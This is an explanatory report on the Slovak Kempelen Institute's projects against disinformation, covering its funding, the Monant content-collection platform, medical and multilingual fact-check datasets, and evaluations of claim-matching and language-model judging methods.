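# The Kempelen Institute's projects against disinformation: Monant, vera.ai, DisAI and related consortia

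## The institute, its funders and its partners

The Kempelen Institute of Intelligent Technologies (KInIT) is an independent, non-profit research institute in Bratislava, Slovakia. Its staff apply artificial intelligence to several fields, including energy and information security, and since 2020 they have also worked on false information online. They build methods that help fact-checkers, journalists and police find and deal with such content. Researchers in this area use "misinformation" for any false or misleading information and "disinformation" for the kind that people spread deliberately.

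Former professors from the informatics faculty of the Slovak University of Technology founded the institute in 2020 with funding from ESET, Tatra banka, Innovatrics, Seesame and Softec. In Innovatrics' *Kempelen Institute of Intelligent Technologies, an International Private Research Lab*, Mária Bieliková, a former dean of the faculty and now KInIT's director general, said one aim was to help young people build careers in Slovakia. The final report on DisAI, one of KInIT's EU projects, published as *Periodic Reporting for period 1* in the EU's research database CORDIS, lists brain drain, academic inbreeding, weak ties between universities and industry, and little experience of competing for grants as problems. Private spending on research was 0.5% of Slovak GDP in 2020, among the lowest shares in the EU, according to KInIT's *DisAI*.

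KInIT relies less on the companies' money than it did. Basic funding, which is mostly donations, fell from 91.6% of income in 2021 to 24.4% in 2025, while grants rose from 0.6% to 58.7%, according to KInIT's *2025 Report* (2026). Over the same period, the staff grew from 24 full-time posts to almost 97. ESET's chief executive still chairs the board of trustees, but KInIT now depends mainly on competitive grants, most of which run out after two or three years.

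Countering disinformation is hard in Slovakia. According to the DisAI report, 56% of surveyed citizens believe in conspiracy theories or misinformation narratives, and only 30% trust news media most of the time. The report gives neither the survey nor its year, so the figures indicate a large problem but can't be used to track it. Slovak is also a low-resource language, meaning one with little data for training AI, and tools that work well in English often work worse in Slovak or don't exist.

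### How fact-checkers work, and where they want help

A fact-checker watches the news and social media and chooses a claim worth checking. It helps to find out first whether a colleague has already checked it. If nobody has, the fact-checker gathers evidence, reaches a verdict and publishes it. The last step is to find reworded or translated copies of the claim, which have usually appeared elsewhere by then.

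Most of KInIT's projects address one of these steps, and they share a few terms. A fact-checked claim is a short statement that a professional fact-checker has examined and rated. Claim matching means finding existing fact-checked claims that fit a new post (papers also call it claim retrieval or previously fact-checked claim detection). The reverse task, finding new articles that repeat a known claim, takes two judgements. Claim presence is whether an article contains the claim. Article stance is whether the article supports the claim, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. Without the stance judgement, a system would flag articles that debunk a false claim along with those that support it.

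A claim-matching system takes a post and returns a ranked list of fact-checks. The standard older way to rank them is BM25, a search formula that scores documents by the words they share with the query. BM25 can work in the monolingual case, where the post and fact-check are in the same language, but it mostly fails in the crosslingual case because, for example, a Slovak post and a German fact-check share few words. Newer systems use text embeddings, which represent texts with similar meanings as similar lists of numbers. Researchers often score the rankings by success@10, the share of posts for which at least one correct fact-check is in the top ten results.

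Other tools give a yes-or-no answer, for example on whether a passage is machine-generated, meaning written by a language model. The usual measures are precision, the share of flagged items that were flagged correctly, and recall, the share the tool flagged of all the items it should have flagged.

KInIT asked fact-checkers which steps they wanted help with. For *Autonomation, not Automation* (2022), Hrckova, Moro and colleagues interviewed nine fact-checkers from five Slovak, Czech and Polish organisations in the winter of 2021–22. "Autonomation" is a term from Toyota's factories for machines that do the tedious work while people still make the judgements. The researchers then picked 13 problems from the interviews and asked 24 fact-checkers in 20 European countries to rate how often each problem came up, from 1 to 6, and how hard it was, from 1 to 5. They multiplied the two medians to give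 each problem a score of up to 30.

The interviewees' biggest problems were monitoring and finding evidence. One interviewee went through lists of notorious sources every morning, some containing about 800 social media pages. Meta's tool for fact-checkers was less relevant in Slavic languages, so some interviewees had created fake profiles that followed suspicious groups so that Facebook would recommend more of them. Interviewees wanted help searching official documents, statistics and hours of video for evidence. They never relied on Wikipedia, which many automated fact-checking datasets use as their source of truth.

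Searching existing fact-checks was more urgent in Eastern Europe than in the West, as was finding other versions of a claim among speakers of low-resource languages. Part of the reason, one interviewee said, is that Russian trolls route stories for Poland through countries such as Germany because Poles distrust Russian sources. The fact-check that a Polish or Slovak newsroom needs may therefore already exist in German. Another fact-checker said that manually searching for other versions of a claim "consumes about half of our time".

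The fact-checkers did not ask for a tool to reach verdicts for them. They enjoyed that part of the work and thought it needed human judgement, and Hrckova and colleagues saw no urgency in automating it.

The study's 24 respondents came from about 62% of the active European signatories of the International Fact-Checking Network, the profession's main body, which is good coverage of a tiny profession. The comparison of East and West is less reliable because there were only around a dozen organisations on each side. The researchers chose the 13 problems partly by whether an AI tool for them looked feasible, so the ranking covers problems that AI might solve and excludes others, such as a shortage of money or staff. The case for claim matching still looks solid to the extent that the interviews and survey agree on it. They agree less on coordination with colleagues abroad, which seemed much more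 pressing in the interviews than in the survey.

### The projects and who pays for them

KInIT developed Monant, the platform it uses to collect articles and posts, internally and without a consortium. Grants fund the other projects below. Dates come from the project list on KInIT's website, but the European Commission's *Research projects help combat disinformation ahead of elections* (2024) gives more exact ones for VIGILANT, and CERTAIN's *lorAI* does so for lorAI. A dash marks a detail missing from KInIT's list.

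| Project and dates | Funder and grant | Coordinator, partners and KInIT's role | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monant, 2020 – ongoing | Internal | KInIT develops it alone | Collecting online content for research |
| CEDMO, Oct 2021 – Mar 2024 | European Union | KInIT a member of a Czech, Polish and Slovak hub | Regional hub against disinformation |
| CEDMO 2.0, May 2024 – Oct 2026 | European Union | KInIT a member, with government, media, industry and non-governmental bodies | Continuing the hub |
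| vera.ai, 15 Sept 2022 – 30 Oct 2025 | Horizon Europe, with UK and Swiss money | CERTH (Greece) coordinates; 14 partners, KInIT among them | Verification tools for journalists and researchers |
| VIGILANT, 1 Nov 2022 – 31 Oct 2025 | Horizon Europe; €3,376,604.50 of a €3,725,130 budget | Dublin coordinates; 16 partners and one associate, KInIT among them | Tools for police investigating disinformation linked to crime |
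| DisAI, Dec 2022 – Nov 2025 | Horizon Europe, Twinning | KInIT coordinates; DFKI (Germany), University of Copenhagen, CERTH | Raising KInIT's research standard, with claim matching as the test case |
| ExU, Nov 2023 – Apr 2025 | European grant outside Horizon Europe | – | Claim matching and stance in many languages |
| AI-CODE, Dec 2023 – Nov 2026 | Horizon Europe | – | Generative AI tools for media professionals |
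| DisAI-AMPLIFIED, July 2024 – June 2026 | Slovak recovery plan | KInIT holds the grant | Extending DisAI to images and interactive fact-checking |
| DisTraceAI, July 2024 – June 2026 | Probably the Slovak recovery plan | – | Detecting narratives in text, to spot campaigns |
| AI-Auditology, Aug 2024 – June 2026 | Probably the Slovak recovery plan | – | Auditing social media recommender and search algorithms |
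| RobIndAI, Nov 2024 – June 2026 | Slovak recovery plan | KInIT holds the grant; Bieliková leads | Sturdier detection of machine-generated text |
| lorAI, 1 Mar 2025 – 28 Feb 2031 | Horizon Europe, Teaming for Excellence; €10.9 million to Slovakia, plus national co-financing | KInIT coordinates; DFKI, CERTH, ADAPT (Ireland) | A centre of excellence for low-resource AI |

Horizon Europe is the EU's main research programme. The Slovak recovery plan covers Slovakia's spending under the EU's post-pandemic recovery fund, and KInIT had eleven projects under it in 2025. DisTraceAI and AI-Auditology probably belong to the plan too, since they have the same June 2026 end date as the projects that certainly do.

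KInIT (2023) put its five grants from 2022, including DisAI, at almost €2 million in total. If vera.ai and VIGILANT were also among the five, as their start dates suggest, KInIT's share of all three projects was less than that total. An even split of the EU's contribution to VIGILANT would give each partner about €211,000, though consortia rarely split funds evenly. Global Trade Alert's *Slovakia* (2025) records the whole €10.9 million for lorAI as a grant to KInIT, more than five times the total of the five 2022 grants.

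CEDMO 2.0 was due to finish in October 2026 and AI-CODE in November, and both months have passed. KInIT's list showed no extension for either as of September 2026. But the list also still gives August 2025 as the end of vera.ai, which got six more weeks. *Dissemination and Outreach Activities Report* (Spangenberg and Gentil, 2025) gives its end date as 30 October 2025, while EU DisinfoLab (2026), another partner, gives 14 November. The listed end dates are therefore planned dates, and CEDMO 2.0 or AI-CODE may also have received extra time.

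### A twinning grant and what it bought

In a research consortium, each partner contributes something it can already do, and the EU pays for the joint result. In vera.ai, universities and institutes developed the methods, and the broadcaster Deutsche Welle and the news agency AFP were among those who tried them out, according to the project's objective in CORDIS's *Fighting online disinformation with trustworthy AI solutions*. VIGILANT was also a consortium, of the type the EU calls an innovation action, and its users were police forces.

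DisAI was funded through Twinning, an EU scheme in which leading institutes train and mentor one from a country with weaker research performance in order to improve that institute. The EU classed DisAI as a "coordination and support action", whereas vera.ai was a "research and innovation action". KInIT coordinated DisAI and was also the institute being trained. DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, contributed expertise in language technology, the University of Copenhagen in language processing and trustworthy AI, and CERTH, a Greek research centre, in disinformation and in combining text and images. DisAI included a research project on claim matching, which served partly as practice, and training for the administrators who write and manage grant applications.

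According to CORDIS, 24 KInIT researchers took part over the three years. The mentors gave four webinars, more than 30 people attended a summer school, and 11 early-career researchers tried to replicate published results. More than 85% of the researchers spent time abroad. The project produced 42 publications, and KInIT submitted 22 grant and project proposals.

Most of these numbers measure activity. The webinar count doesn't show how much anyone learned, and the count of 22 submitted proposals doesn't show how many won. The publication count comes closer to measuring research, but CORDIS describes the papers as "targeting" top language-processing conferences such as ACL and EMNLP, and they may not all have appeared there. Paper counts are also uncertain, since KInIT's annual report gives 56 accepted papers for 2025 in one part and 39 in another.

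Acceptance at selective conferences and use of the work by outsiders would be better evidence of quality. KInIT reports that the number of its papers at top venues nearly doubled between 2024 and 2025. According to CORDIS, other researchers have used MultiClaim, the project's dataset of fact-checked claims. The report also mentions a rise in the researchers' average h-index (an h-index of ten means that ten of a researcher's papers have each been cited at least ten times), but it gives no figure, and an individual's h-index cannot fall over time.

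Even the good signs are hard to credit to DisAI alone. vera.ai and VIGILANT ran in the same three years, and the institute was hiring fast throughout, so nobody can say how KInIT would have done without the mentors.

The clearest result of the twinning is probably lorAI (Low Resource AI). Winning it took the skill that DisAI set out to teach, and two of DisAI's three mentors, DFKI and CERTH, joined as partners, along with the Irish research centre ADAPT. KInIT's *lorAI* calls it the largest European AI project that a Slovak institution has coordinated. It covers AI for cases where data, labels or computing power are scarce. Its topics include fact-checking, social media auditing, Slovak language models and the management of energy use, so disinformation makes up a smaller share of lorAI than it did of DisAI. The project spent much of its first year mapping KInIT's internal processes and starting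 staff exchanges. DisAI-AMPLIFIED, a smaller successor to DisAI, stayed closer to the original subject and was due to end in June 2026.

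## Collecting and labelling articles with Monant

Monant is older than KInIT, although the institute's project list dates it from 2020. A team at the informatics faculty of the Slovak University of Technology, where KInIT's founders had been professors, was already working on the platform in 2019. That May, Žatková, Srba and Móro presented it in Bratislava, in *Data-driven Approaches for Detection of Antisocial Behavior* (2019), as a platform for monitoring antisocial behaviour, in which they included both hate speech and fake news. They said the field lacked both rich datasets and platforms for running detection methods. A team of their students had built the first prototype. Srba, Moro and colleagues then described the platform in *Monant* (2019), a paper for a workshop in Paris. The programme of ROME 2019's *Workshop on Reducing Online Misinformation Exposure* (2019) lists the paper as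 a poster for 25 July.

Public grants paid for much of the early work. The acknowledgements in *FireAnt* (Pecher, Srba and colleagues, 2021), a paper on a Monant demonstration tool, list two grants from the Slovak Research and Development Agency and two from the country's Scientific Grant Agency. One, APVV-17-0267, funded a project on recognising antisocial behaviour in online communities. This is almost certainly REBELION, whose university website the team gave as its own in a 2019 talk. Another has a code beginning SK-IL, which suggests a joint scheme with Israel, and it may have funded the separate project on medical misinformation that the team mentioned in the same talk.

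By 2022 the team had moved to KInIT. The team's dataset paper from that year acknowledges support from the Slovak education ministry, CEDMO and TAILOR (a project under Horizon 2020, the EU programme before Horizon Europe). KInIT develops Monant internally, but grants supported work that used it.

### From a web page to a stored record

Collection starts with data providers, small programs that each fetch one kind of content. A crawler follows links through a website and downloads the pages. A parser extracts the title, text, author and other details. An API adapter requests structured data from a service. Srba, Moro and colleagues describe general parsers in *Monant Medical Misinformation Dataset* (2022) for RSS feeds (the lists of new items that many sites publish), WordPress sites and Google's fact-check search tool. Some sites, such as the fact-checker Snopes, needed their own crawler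 and parser.

A monitor specifies which data providers to run, how often and with what settings, and it can chain them. For example, one provider finds the address of a new article in an RSS feed, and a second then downloads the full text. The 2019 prototype scheduled these jobs with Celery and RabbitMQ, two general tools for queuing tasks. According to KInIT's *Monant*, the platform now uses Apache Airflow, an open-source program that starts jobs at set times and in the right order.

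Monant puts everything in one central store, in the same format whatever the source. It keeps annotations separate from the original content and records whether a person or a model made each one, and by which method. Recording who made each label matters because in the medical dataset the models' labels outnumber the human ones by about 90 to 1. Researchers access the store through a REST API, a standard way for programs to exchange data over the web. Their programs can also write results back, so one detection method can use another's output without sharing any code.

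According to KInIT, Monant can monitor news sites, blogs, fact-checking portals and social media. By February 2022 it held about 885,000 articles from 256 sources, 10,000 fact-checking articles from 17 sites and 780,000 comments posted under articles. Most of the content was in English, Slovak or Czech. Monant also recorded the number of Facebook likes and shares for each article at regular intervals.

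On the medical dataset's download page, also titled *Monant Medical Misinformation Dataset*, Srba, Pecher and colleagues limit the data to research use. Applicants must write from the address of a university or other research institution and may not pass the data on. Anyone who wants the live API must also explain how they plan to use it. KInIT names fact-checking as one use of Monant, but a newsroom without an academic partner can't obtain this dataset under those terms. At one count, the page had 318 views and 18 downloads, which is low even for a specialised dataset.

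### Early trials and FireAnt

For the first trial, the team collected 40,198 articles from 23 sites in the Natural News network, whose main site appears on expert lists of unreliable sources. They searched the articles for 139 supposed cancer treatments. Žatková and colleagues reported that 6,222 articles, or 15.5%, contained at least one. The most common were antioxidants, in 2,459 articles, and herbalism, in 1,715. The team checked whether an article contained a claim but not whether it supported the claim, so the count may include warnings against the treatments.

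The web portal FireAnt built on the same idea. It searched medical articles for claims that human experts had already fact-checked, and showed users the results with an explanation. Users could also ask a chatbot questions, and experts could submit corrections to the system. Pecher and colleagues chose this approach because most detectors classified articles by features such as style, couldn't explain their results and made mistakes when the subject changed. When FireAnt matched a claim, the reader could look up the fact-check to see the reasoning. But such a system can't catch a false claim that nobody has checked yet.

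### Building the medical dataset

The 2022 dataset used the same approach on a larger scale. Srba and colleagues began with English-language medical sites from expert lists such as Media Bias/Fact Check, which rates news outlets, and added others that these sites often linked to. They collected about 317,000 articles from 207 sources, most of them published from 2010 to 2021. Only 70 of the sources had a reliability rating, but they published 95% of the articles. Sources rated "unreliable" published 56% of all articles, and those rated "reliable" published 39%.

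The roughly 3,500 fact-checked claims came from seven sites, including Snopes, Full Fact and Health Feedback, with some additions from a published list of unproven cancer treatments. The sites use different rating scales, so the team converted them to one with six values, from false to true plus "mixture" and "unknown". On this scale, 983 claims were rated false and 259 true. Another 58% were unknown, mostly because they came from MetaFact, where a claim has no rating until enough experts have assessed it. Finding an unknown claim in an article doesn't help determine whether the article is accurate.

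This many articles and claims make about 1.1 billion possible pairs, nearly all of them unrelated. The team first used each claim as a search query, ranked the articles by BM25 and kept those that scored more than two-thirds as high as the top result. From these it drew 200 pairs at random. Annotators agreed on 197, and the claim was present in only about 10% of them. Some claims were so general ("There are more doctors") that they matched many articles. For the next 376 pairs, the team removed such claims by hand and replaced the search with its own claim-presence method. It also replaced its spreadsheets with a mobile-friendly web application that highlighted the sentences closest to the claim.

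Annotators had four options for claim presence:

- Present: a sentence or paragraph contains the claim, in the same words or others.
- Suggestive: the article implies the claim but never makes it. One example is an article that uses anecdotes to suggest that flu vaccines don't work.
- Not present.
- Can't tell.

If they chose either of the first two, they also labelled the article's stance, again with a "can't tell" option.

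The 28 annotators were members of the research team, other researchers and master's students. They didn't need medical training, since fact-checkers had already rated the claims. A label counted only if at least two annotators agreed. When the first two disagreed, up to three more people labelled the pair, and the team dropped it if there was still no agreement. Only 8.57% of the claim-presence labels and 6.94% of the stance labels needed an extra annotator, so the labels look dependable, though dropping unresolved pairs removed the hardest cases from the test.

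In the final set of 573 pairs, the claim is present in 323 (counting "suggestive" as present) and absent from 250. The team selected most of the pairs with its own claim-presence method, then tested the method on the same pairs. An article that repeats a claim in words the method can't recognise was unlikely to get into the set, so the recall figures are probably too high.

### Three ways to find a claim

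The first method matches words. It splits the claim into single words, pairs and triples, and gives more weight to those that are rare across all the articles. Then it looks for sentences containing them, allowing synonyms for specialist terms, and calculates the share of the total weight found.

The second method uses text embeddings to measure how close the claim is to the article's title and to the five most similar sentences, then averages the two results.

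The combined method, which the team first used in FireAnt, matches words as before but multiplies each match's weight by the similarity between the whole sentence and the claim, so a shared phrase counts for less in a sentence about something else.

Each method gives a score, and the claim counts as present if the score is above a threshold. The team set the thresholds to give all three methods a recall of roughly 0.4, so that their precision can be compared. Accuracy in the table is the share of all pairs that the method classified correctly.

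| Method | Precision | Recall | Accuracy, 2019–20 pairs | Accuracy, 2021 pairs | Accuracy, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word matching | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.62 |
| Embedding similarity | 0.79 | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| Combined | 0.91 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.67 |

The combined method found about 145 of the 323 pairs in which the claim was present, and wrongly flagged about 14 of the other 250. A fact-checker using it to look for copies of a claim would get few false leads but miss more than half of the copies. A lower threshold would find more copies but produce more false leads.

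The precision of 0.91 probably depends on the test set, where 56% of the pairs contained the claim. If only 10% did, as in the first batch, and the method still found 45% of those pairs and wrongly flagged 5% of the rest, about half of the pairs it flagged would be wrong. Srba and colleagues didn't report checking by hand a sample of the roughly 51,000 pairs in which the combined method predicted that a claim was present, so the precision on those pairs is uncertain.

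The team labelled 439 pairs in 2019 and early 2020 and another 134 in June 2021. The combined method's accuracy fell from 0.71 to 0.56 on the later pairs. After reading through the errors, the team ruled out new COVID-19 topics as the cause. Most often, the method had matched articles to only part of a claim. For "Omega-3 fatty acids decrease triglycerides", it returned articles about other effects of omega-3. The team suggested a stricter threshold for such cases.

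The omega-3 error is a weakness, but it can't account for most of the drop in accuracy. An accuracy of 0.56 on 134 pairs means about 59 errors, and the method made only about 14 false matches in the two samples together. At least 45 of the 59 errors must have been claims that it missed. A better explanation is that the claim was present in 75% of the later pairs, compared with 51% of the earlier ones, and the method is much worse at finding claims than at ruling them out. Even if it had found and ruled out claims at the same rates in both samples, its accuracy would have dropped from about 0.70 to 0.57. A stricter threshold would make it miss even more claims.

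### Article stance and the predicted labels

For article stance, the team trained its models on the earlier pairs and tested them on 99 of the later ones. The best model selected the three sentences closest to the claim, along with the sentences just before and after each, and passed them to a small neural network. The neighbouring sentences helped because the argument about a claim often appears next to the claim. The team trained the network first on about 20,450 examples from the Fake News Challenge, a 2017 competition, and then on its own pairs. The model reached 73% accuracy, against 63% without the competition data. Four models from the competition scored between 10% and 48%.

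However, 74 of the 99 test articles supported the claim, so a program that always answered "supporting" would have scored 75%. On the earlier pairs, the model scored 74%, against 61% for the constant answer. It had learned something about stance, but the later test is too small and lopsided to show how much.

The team then ran the best claim-presence and stance methods over the whole collection and linked 11% of the articles to at least one claim. Each link also got a truth rating. An article that supports a false claim counts as false on that point, and one that contradicts it counts as true. Because many claims had no rating, 62% of the links were labelled unknown.

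Of the links from unreliable sources, 22% were false and 17% true. For reliable sources, the figures were 17% and 20%. Srba and colleagues took this as a sign that a source's reputation isn't enough to label its articles. They may be right, but errors in the stance labels would also narrow the gap, because whenever the model mistakes a reliable source's debunking article for a supportive one, it labels that article false.

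These scores are now out of date. The team itself expected better results from transformers, the kind of neural network behind today's language models. The methods also handled only English text, so they missed any claim inside a screenshot or meme. The hand-labelled pairs can still serve as a small test for newer systems.

### What Monant has done since 2022

In 2022 the team planned to add more languages and to use its claim and stance labels in automated audits of how much misinformation social media platforms recommend. Srba, first author on both Monant papers, now works mainly on auditing social media algorithms, according to KInIT.

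Monant's part in KInIT's later projects is harder to establish. An interview in The Slovak Spectator (2024) describes a fact-check database collected under CEDMO as the largest at the time. Monant was gathering fact-checks from 17 sites by 2022, so it may well have supplied part of that database. In VIGILANT, KInIT was responsible for sourcing and preparing online content, and the team listed in KInIT's *VIGILANT* (2022) includes two of Monant's engineers. This suggests that the projects shared code, or at least experience, but it doesn't prove that VIGILANT's police tools ran on Monant.

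It is unclear whether the platform still runs in 2026. KInIT's project list marks it as ongoing, but other entries on the list are out of date. KInIT describes Monant in the present tense, but still lists an engineer who left in June 2025 as current. The detailed figures on what Monant had collected stop at 1 February 2022.

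## Finding existing fact-checks across languages in DisAI

*SemEval-2025 Task 7* (Peng, Moro and colleagues, 2025) illustrates claim matching, the main research topic of DisAI, with a German social media post. The post said that anyone who believes in elections must also believe that the public order office cleans the kitchen. Text in an attached image added that an "occupier statute" would become invalid if turnout fell below 50%. A fact-checker linked the post to the claim "Germany is an occupied country." Although both texts were written in German, they have only the words for "is" and "a" in common, so BM25 has almost no shared words to match.

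Peng and colleagues define success@10 as

$$\text{success@10} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}(\text{a relevant claim is in the top 10 for post } i)$$

where N is the number of posts and **1**(·) equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a system handles five posts, and the first correct fact-check for each comes 1st, 4th, 10th, 12th and 60th. Three of the five are in the top ten, so the score is 3/5, or 0.6. Tenth place counts as much as first, and a second correct fact-check for the same post adds nothing.

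### Building MultiClaim

To train and test such systems, researchers need real posts already matched to fact-checks. Pikuliak, Srba and colleagues published such a dataset, MultiClaim, in *Multilingual Previously Fact-Checked Claim Retrieval* (2023), with funding from CEDMO and DisAI. It has 205,751 fact-checks in 39 languages from 142 organisations, 28,092 posts in 27 languages from Facebook, Instagram and Twitter, and 31,305 pairs that link the two. The team collected it with Monant, so it is almost certainly the CEDMO database that The Slovak Spectator described.

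Some of the pairs came from ClaimReview, a standard set of labels that fact-checkers add to their web pages so that search engines can read the claim and the verdict. One field can link to posts in which the claim appeared, and the team collected those posts. Hrckova and colleagues had urged fact-checkers to fill in this field more often, to help research on small languages. Other pairs came from the warnings that Facebook and Instagram put on flagged posts. The team followed links to posts on the two platforms, using only fact-checks by the news agency AFP, then recorded which fact-checks each post's warning linked to. These could include fact-checks by other organisations.

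Either way, a professional had already made the match, so the team didn't need annotators as it had for the medical dataset. Three of the researchers checked 100 random pairs and found that the text alone supported 87 of them. The other 13 depended on a picture or video.

MultiClaim's coverage is very uneven across languages, with 85,814 fact-checks in English but only 260 in Slovak and 254 in Czech. Only 4,212 pairs of posts and fact-checks are crosslingual, and most of these link a post in an Asian language to an English fact-check. There are hardly any Polish or Slovak posts paired with German fact-checks, the case that Central European fact-checkers had described.

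### What the first scores missed

Pikuliak and colleagues tested BM25 and 20 embedding models on the original texts and on machine translations into English. They defined success@10 as the share of pairs in which the linked fact-check ranked in the top ten, averaged over languages.

| Method | Text | Monolingual | Crosslingual |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | Original | 0.62 | 0.06 |
| BM25 | English translation | 0.78 | 0.39 |
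| Best multilingual embedding models | Original | 0.70 | 0.22 |
| Best English embedding model | English translation | 0.83 | 0.56 |

In 2023, translating everything into English worked best. The two score columns aren't fully comparable, because the monolingual tests covered only fact-checks in the post's own language, while the crosslingual tests covered all 205,751. Part of the gap comes from the larger number of possible wrong answers in the crosslingual tests.

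The team restricted the monolingual search because of same-language bias, the tendency of a method to return fact-checks in the language of the post. When BM25 searched the original texts in all languages, 69% of its top ten results were in the post's language, compared with 16–17% for the multilingual models. This effectively gave BM25 a smaller pool to search, and without the restriction it would have scored higher than a multilingual model that represented the text's meaning more accurately. Some same-language bias is useful, though. The claim "Educational institutions are reopening from January 18" names no country, but if the original is in Bengali, it is probably about Bangladesh.

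Missing pairs distorted the scores more. The team ran six methods on the 87 posts from its earlier check and judged all 3,390 distinct results by hand. It found 719 correct pairs, of which only 96 were in the MultiClaim dataset. Nearly half of the 719 linked a post to a fact-check written in neither the post's language nor English, a combination that MultiClaim almost entirely lacks.

A system gets no credit for finding a correct match that is missing from the dataset. Once the team counted the new pairs, the best English model found at least one correct fact-check for 93% of the posts, up from 70%. But its recall, the share of all known correct fact-checks that it put in the top ten, fell from 0.69 to 0.59. Even 0.59 is probably too high, because the team could count only pairs that at least one of the six methods had found. So the systems were more useful than their original scores indicated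 to a fact-checker who needs one existing verdict, but less useful to one who wants every version of a claim.

Outside researchers have used MultiClaim to study how claims repeat. In *MultiClaimNet*, Panchendrarajan, Míguez and Zubiaga (2025) used language models to sort 85,300 of its claims into about 30,900 groups, with the claims in each group all about the same fact. Nearly half of the groups contained more than one language. Half of the repeats came within 1.6 days of the first claim in the group, so a database updated with new fact-checks only once a week would miss many of them.

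### The SemEval-2025 competition

DisAI's partners then ran a shared task, a competition in which all teams work on the same data, at the SemEval workshop. It drew 179 registered participants, and 31 teams submitted results. The test used new posts dated up to March 2024 and a pool of 272,447 fact-checks. The winning team, PINGAN AI, scored 0.960 on the monolingual track and 0.859 on the crosslingual track. The best model from 2023 scored 0.730 and 0.705 on the same test.

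Monolingual pairs inflated the crosslingual score. They made up 36% of the 5,322 test pairs, and the organisers included them to stop teams from simply ignoring fact-checks in the post's language. If the winner did as well on them as on the monolingual track, its score on truly crosslingual posts was roughly 0.80. Another 44% of the pairs linked Hindi posts to English fact-checks. The organisers left out languages with too few pairs, including Slovak and Czech.

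Peng and colleagues concluded that systems still struggle with languages missing from their training data, since most did worse on Polish and Turkish. The scores only partly support this. The winner got 0.926 on Polish and 0.948 on Turkish, but it also got 0.926 on Portuguese and 0.916 on English, which both had thousands of training pairs. Polish was also the worst language for BM25, which needs no training, so the Polish posts may just be hard. Turkish is slightly better evidence, because it was the third-easiest of the ten languages for Multilingual E5, an embedding model the organisers used without further training, but only the seventh-easiest for the winner.

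Neither of the top two teams published a description of its system. The third-placed team on the monolingual track described its system in *TIFIN India at SemEval-2025* (Devadiga, Suneesh and colleagues, 2025). The system combined several steps that other teams also used.

1. A language model translates all posts and fact-checked claims into English.
2. An embedding model with 400 million parameters finds the 50 claims closest to each post. The team had fine-tuned it by showing it posts with correct and incorrect claims, so that correct pairs moved closer together and incorrect ones further apart. It used "hard negatives", wrong claims that look right, such as a different claim about German sovereignty for the post above. Pikuliak and colleagues had used random wrong claims, which their models quickly learned to reject.
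3. A larger language model, Qwen2.5-72B, reads the 50 claims and picks the best ten.
4. The system merges these ten with the embedding model's own top ten. Each claim scores 1/(k + rank) on each list, where k is a constant, and the system adds the two scores. A claim near the top of both lists therefore beats one near the top of only one.

The system scored 0.938 and 0.810. The Romanian team RACAI skipped both translation and re-ranking, used a multilingual model with nine billion parameters on the original texts, and scored 0.938 and 0.825. Translation no longer had the clear advantage it had in 2023. Smaller models did almost as well. Rastogi (2025), in *fact check AI at SemEval-2025 Task 7*, used only models with fewer than 500 million parameters, which a newsroom could run on modest hardware, and scored 0.923 and 0.798.

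It is less clear whether re-ranking is worth the extra computing. Peng and colleagues found no conclusive evidence that it helps in general, though the gains seemed larger in the crosslingual track. *Multilingual vs Crosslingual Retrieval of Fact-Checked Claims* (Ramponi, Rovera and colleagues, 2025), a study by KInIT and the Italian institute FBK, compared methods on 283 language combinations. Re-ranking with a language model gave the best results, followed by fine-tuning with hard negatives.

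### Language models as judges

Even a good top-ten list contains wrong answers, which a fact-checker would have to read and discard. Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Multilingual Previously Fact-Checked Claim Detection*, tested whether language models could do this instead. Six annotators labelled the AMC-16K dataset, which contains 16,000 pairs of posts and fact-checks in 20 languages, including Slovak, and found 16% of the pairs relevant.

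A program that always answered "irrelevant" would be right 84% of the time. The researchers therefore used macro F1, which combines precision and recall into one score for each of the two answers and averages the two scores. That program would score about 46 out of 100 on macro F1.

Mistral Large did best of the seven models, scoring 82.5 on monolingual pairs and 80.5 on crosslingual ones with ten labelled examples in its prompt. Qwen2.5 7B, a far smaller model, reached 80.7 and 75.2 when prompted to reason step by step. Scores were lower for Slavic languages, Hungarian and Burmese. Translation into English still helped some models a great deal. With examples in the prompt, it raised Llama 3.1 70B's score on monolingual pairs from 60.6 to 77.0.

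The researchers read 420 of the models' mistakes. In about 65%, the model had treated a shared topic as a shared claim, much as Monant's older method did with omega-3. All seven models date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones probably do better. The labels limit how precisely anyone can measure performance, because only one person labelled each pair, and in a separate test the annotators' agreement was 0.62, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

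### Two kinds of bias

The lower scores for some languages led to a second study, *Investigating Language and Retrieval Bias in Multilingual Previously Fact-Checked Claim Detection* (Vykopal, Karamolegkou and colleagues, 2025). The team translated the instructions for six models, four of them new to the comparison, into all the languages of AMC-16K and compared the results with those for English instructions. Given a bare question, Qwen3 14B scored nine points lower on monolingual pairs when the instructions weren't in English. When the instructions included a task description and examples, their language changed the scores of five of the six models by less than a point. A newsroom can therefore avoid most of this problem with fuller instructions. But the comparison covers only the language of the instructions, so it doesn't show that the models judge Slovak posts as well as English ones.

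The study also introduced the term "retrieval bias" for a system's tendency to return certain fact-checks regardless of the post's content. In a test on 1,239 pairs, Multilingual E5 ranked a fragment of JavaScript code first 12 times, more often than any other result, and a Google Drive link first five times. Better cleaning of the database would remove both. The system also returned many claims about COVID-19 and Ukraine, but these are weaker evidence of bias because both topics were common in the data.

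A language model can filter out some of these results. Filtering with Qwen3 8B raised the share of posts with a correct fact-check in first place from 38.8% to 63.1%. With Llama 3.1 8B the share barely changed, at 38.9%, so the benefit depends on the model used.

### Matching images as well as text

Text-only systems can't handle pairs like the 13 in MultiClaim that depended on a picture or video. *Multimodal and Multilingual Fact-Checked Article Retrieval*, a paper by Papadopoulos, Beňová and colleagues from CERTH and KInIT, introduced a dataset with images, M3-Check, and a system called FACTOR. KInIT's *Multimodal Fact-Check Retrieval* (2025) describes how FACTOR works. One existing model embeds the text, another embeds the first image, and a text-recognition program extracts any words in the image, which are also embedded. A much smaller model then combines the three embeddings into one.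 Images help partly because fact-checkers often reprint the picture from the post, but they also tend to cross it out, which makes any text in it harder for programs to recognize. CORDIS reports that FACTOR beat systems that used only text or only images, but gives no scores.

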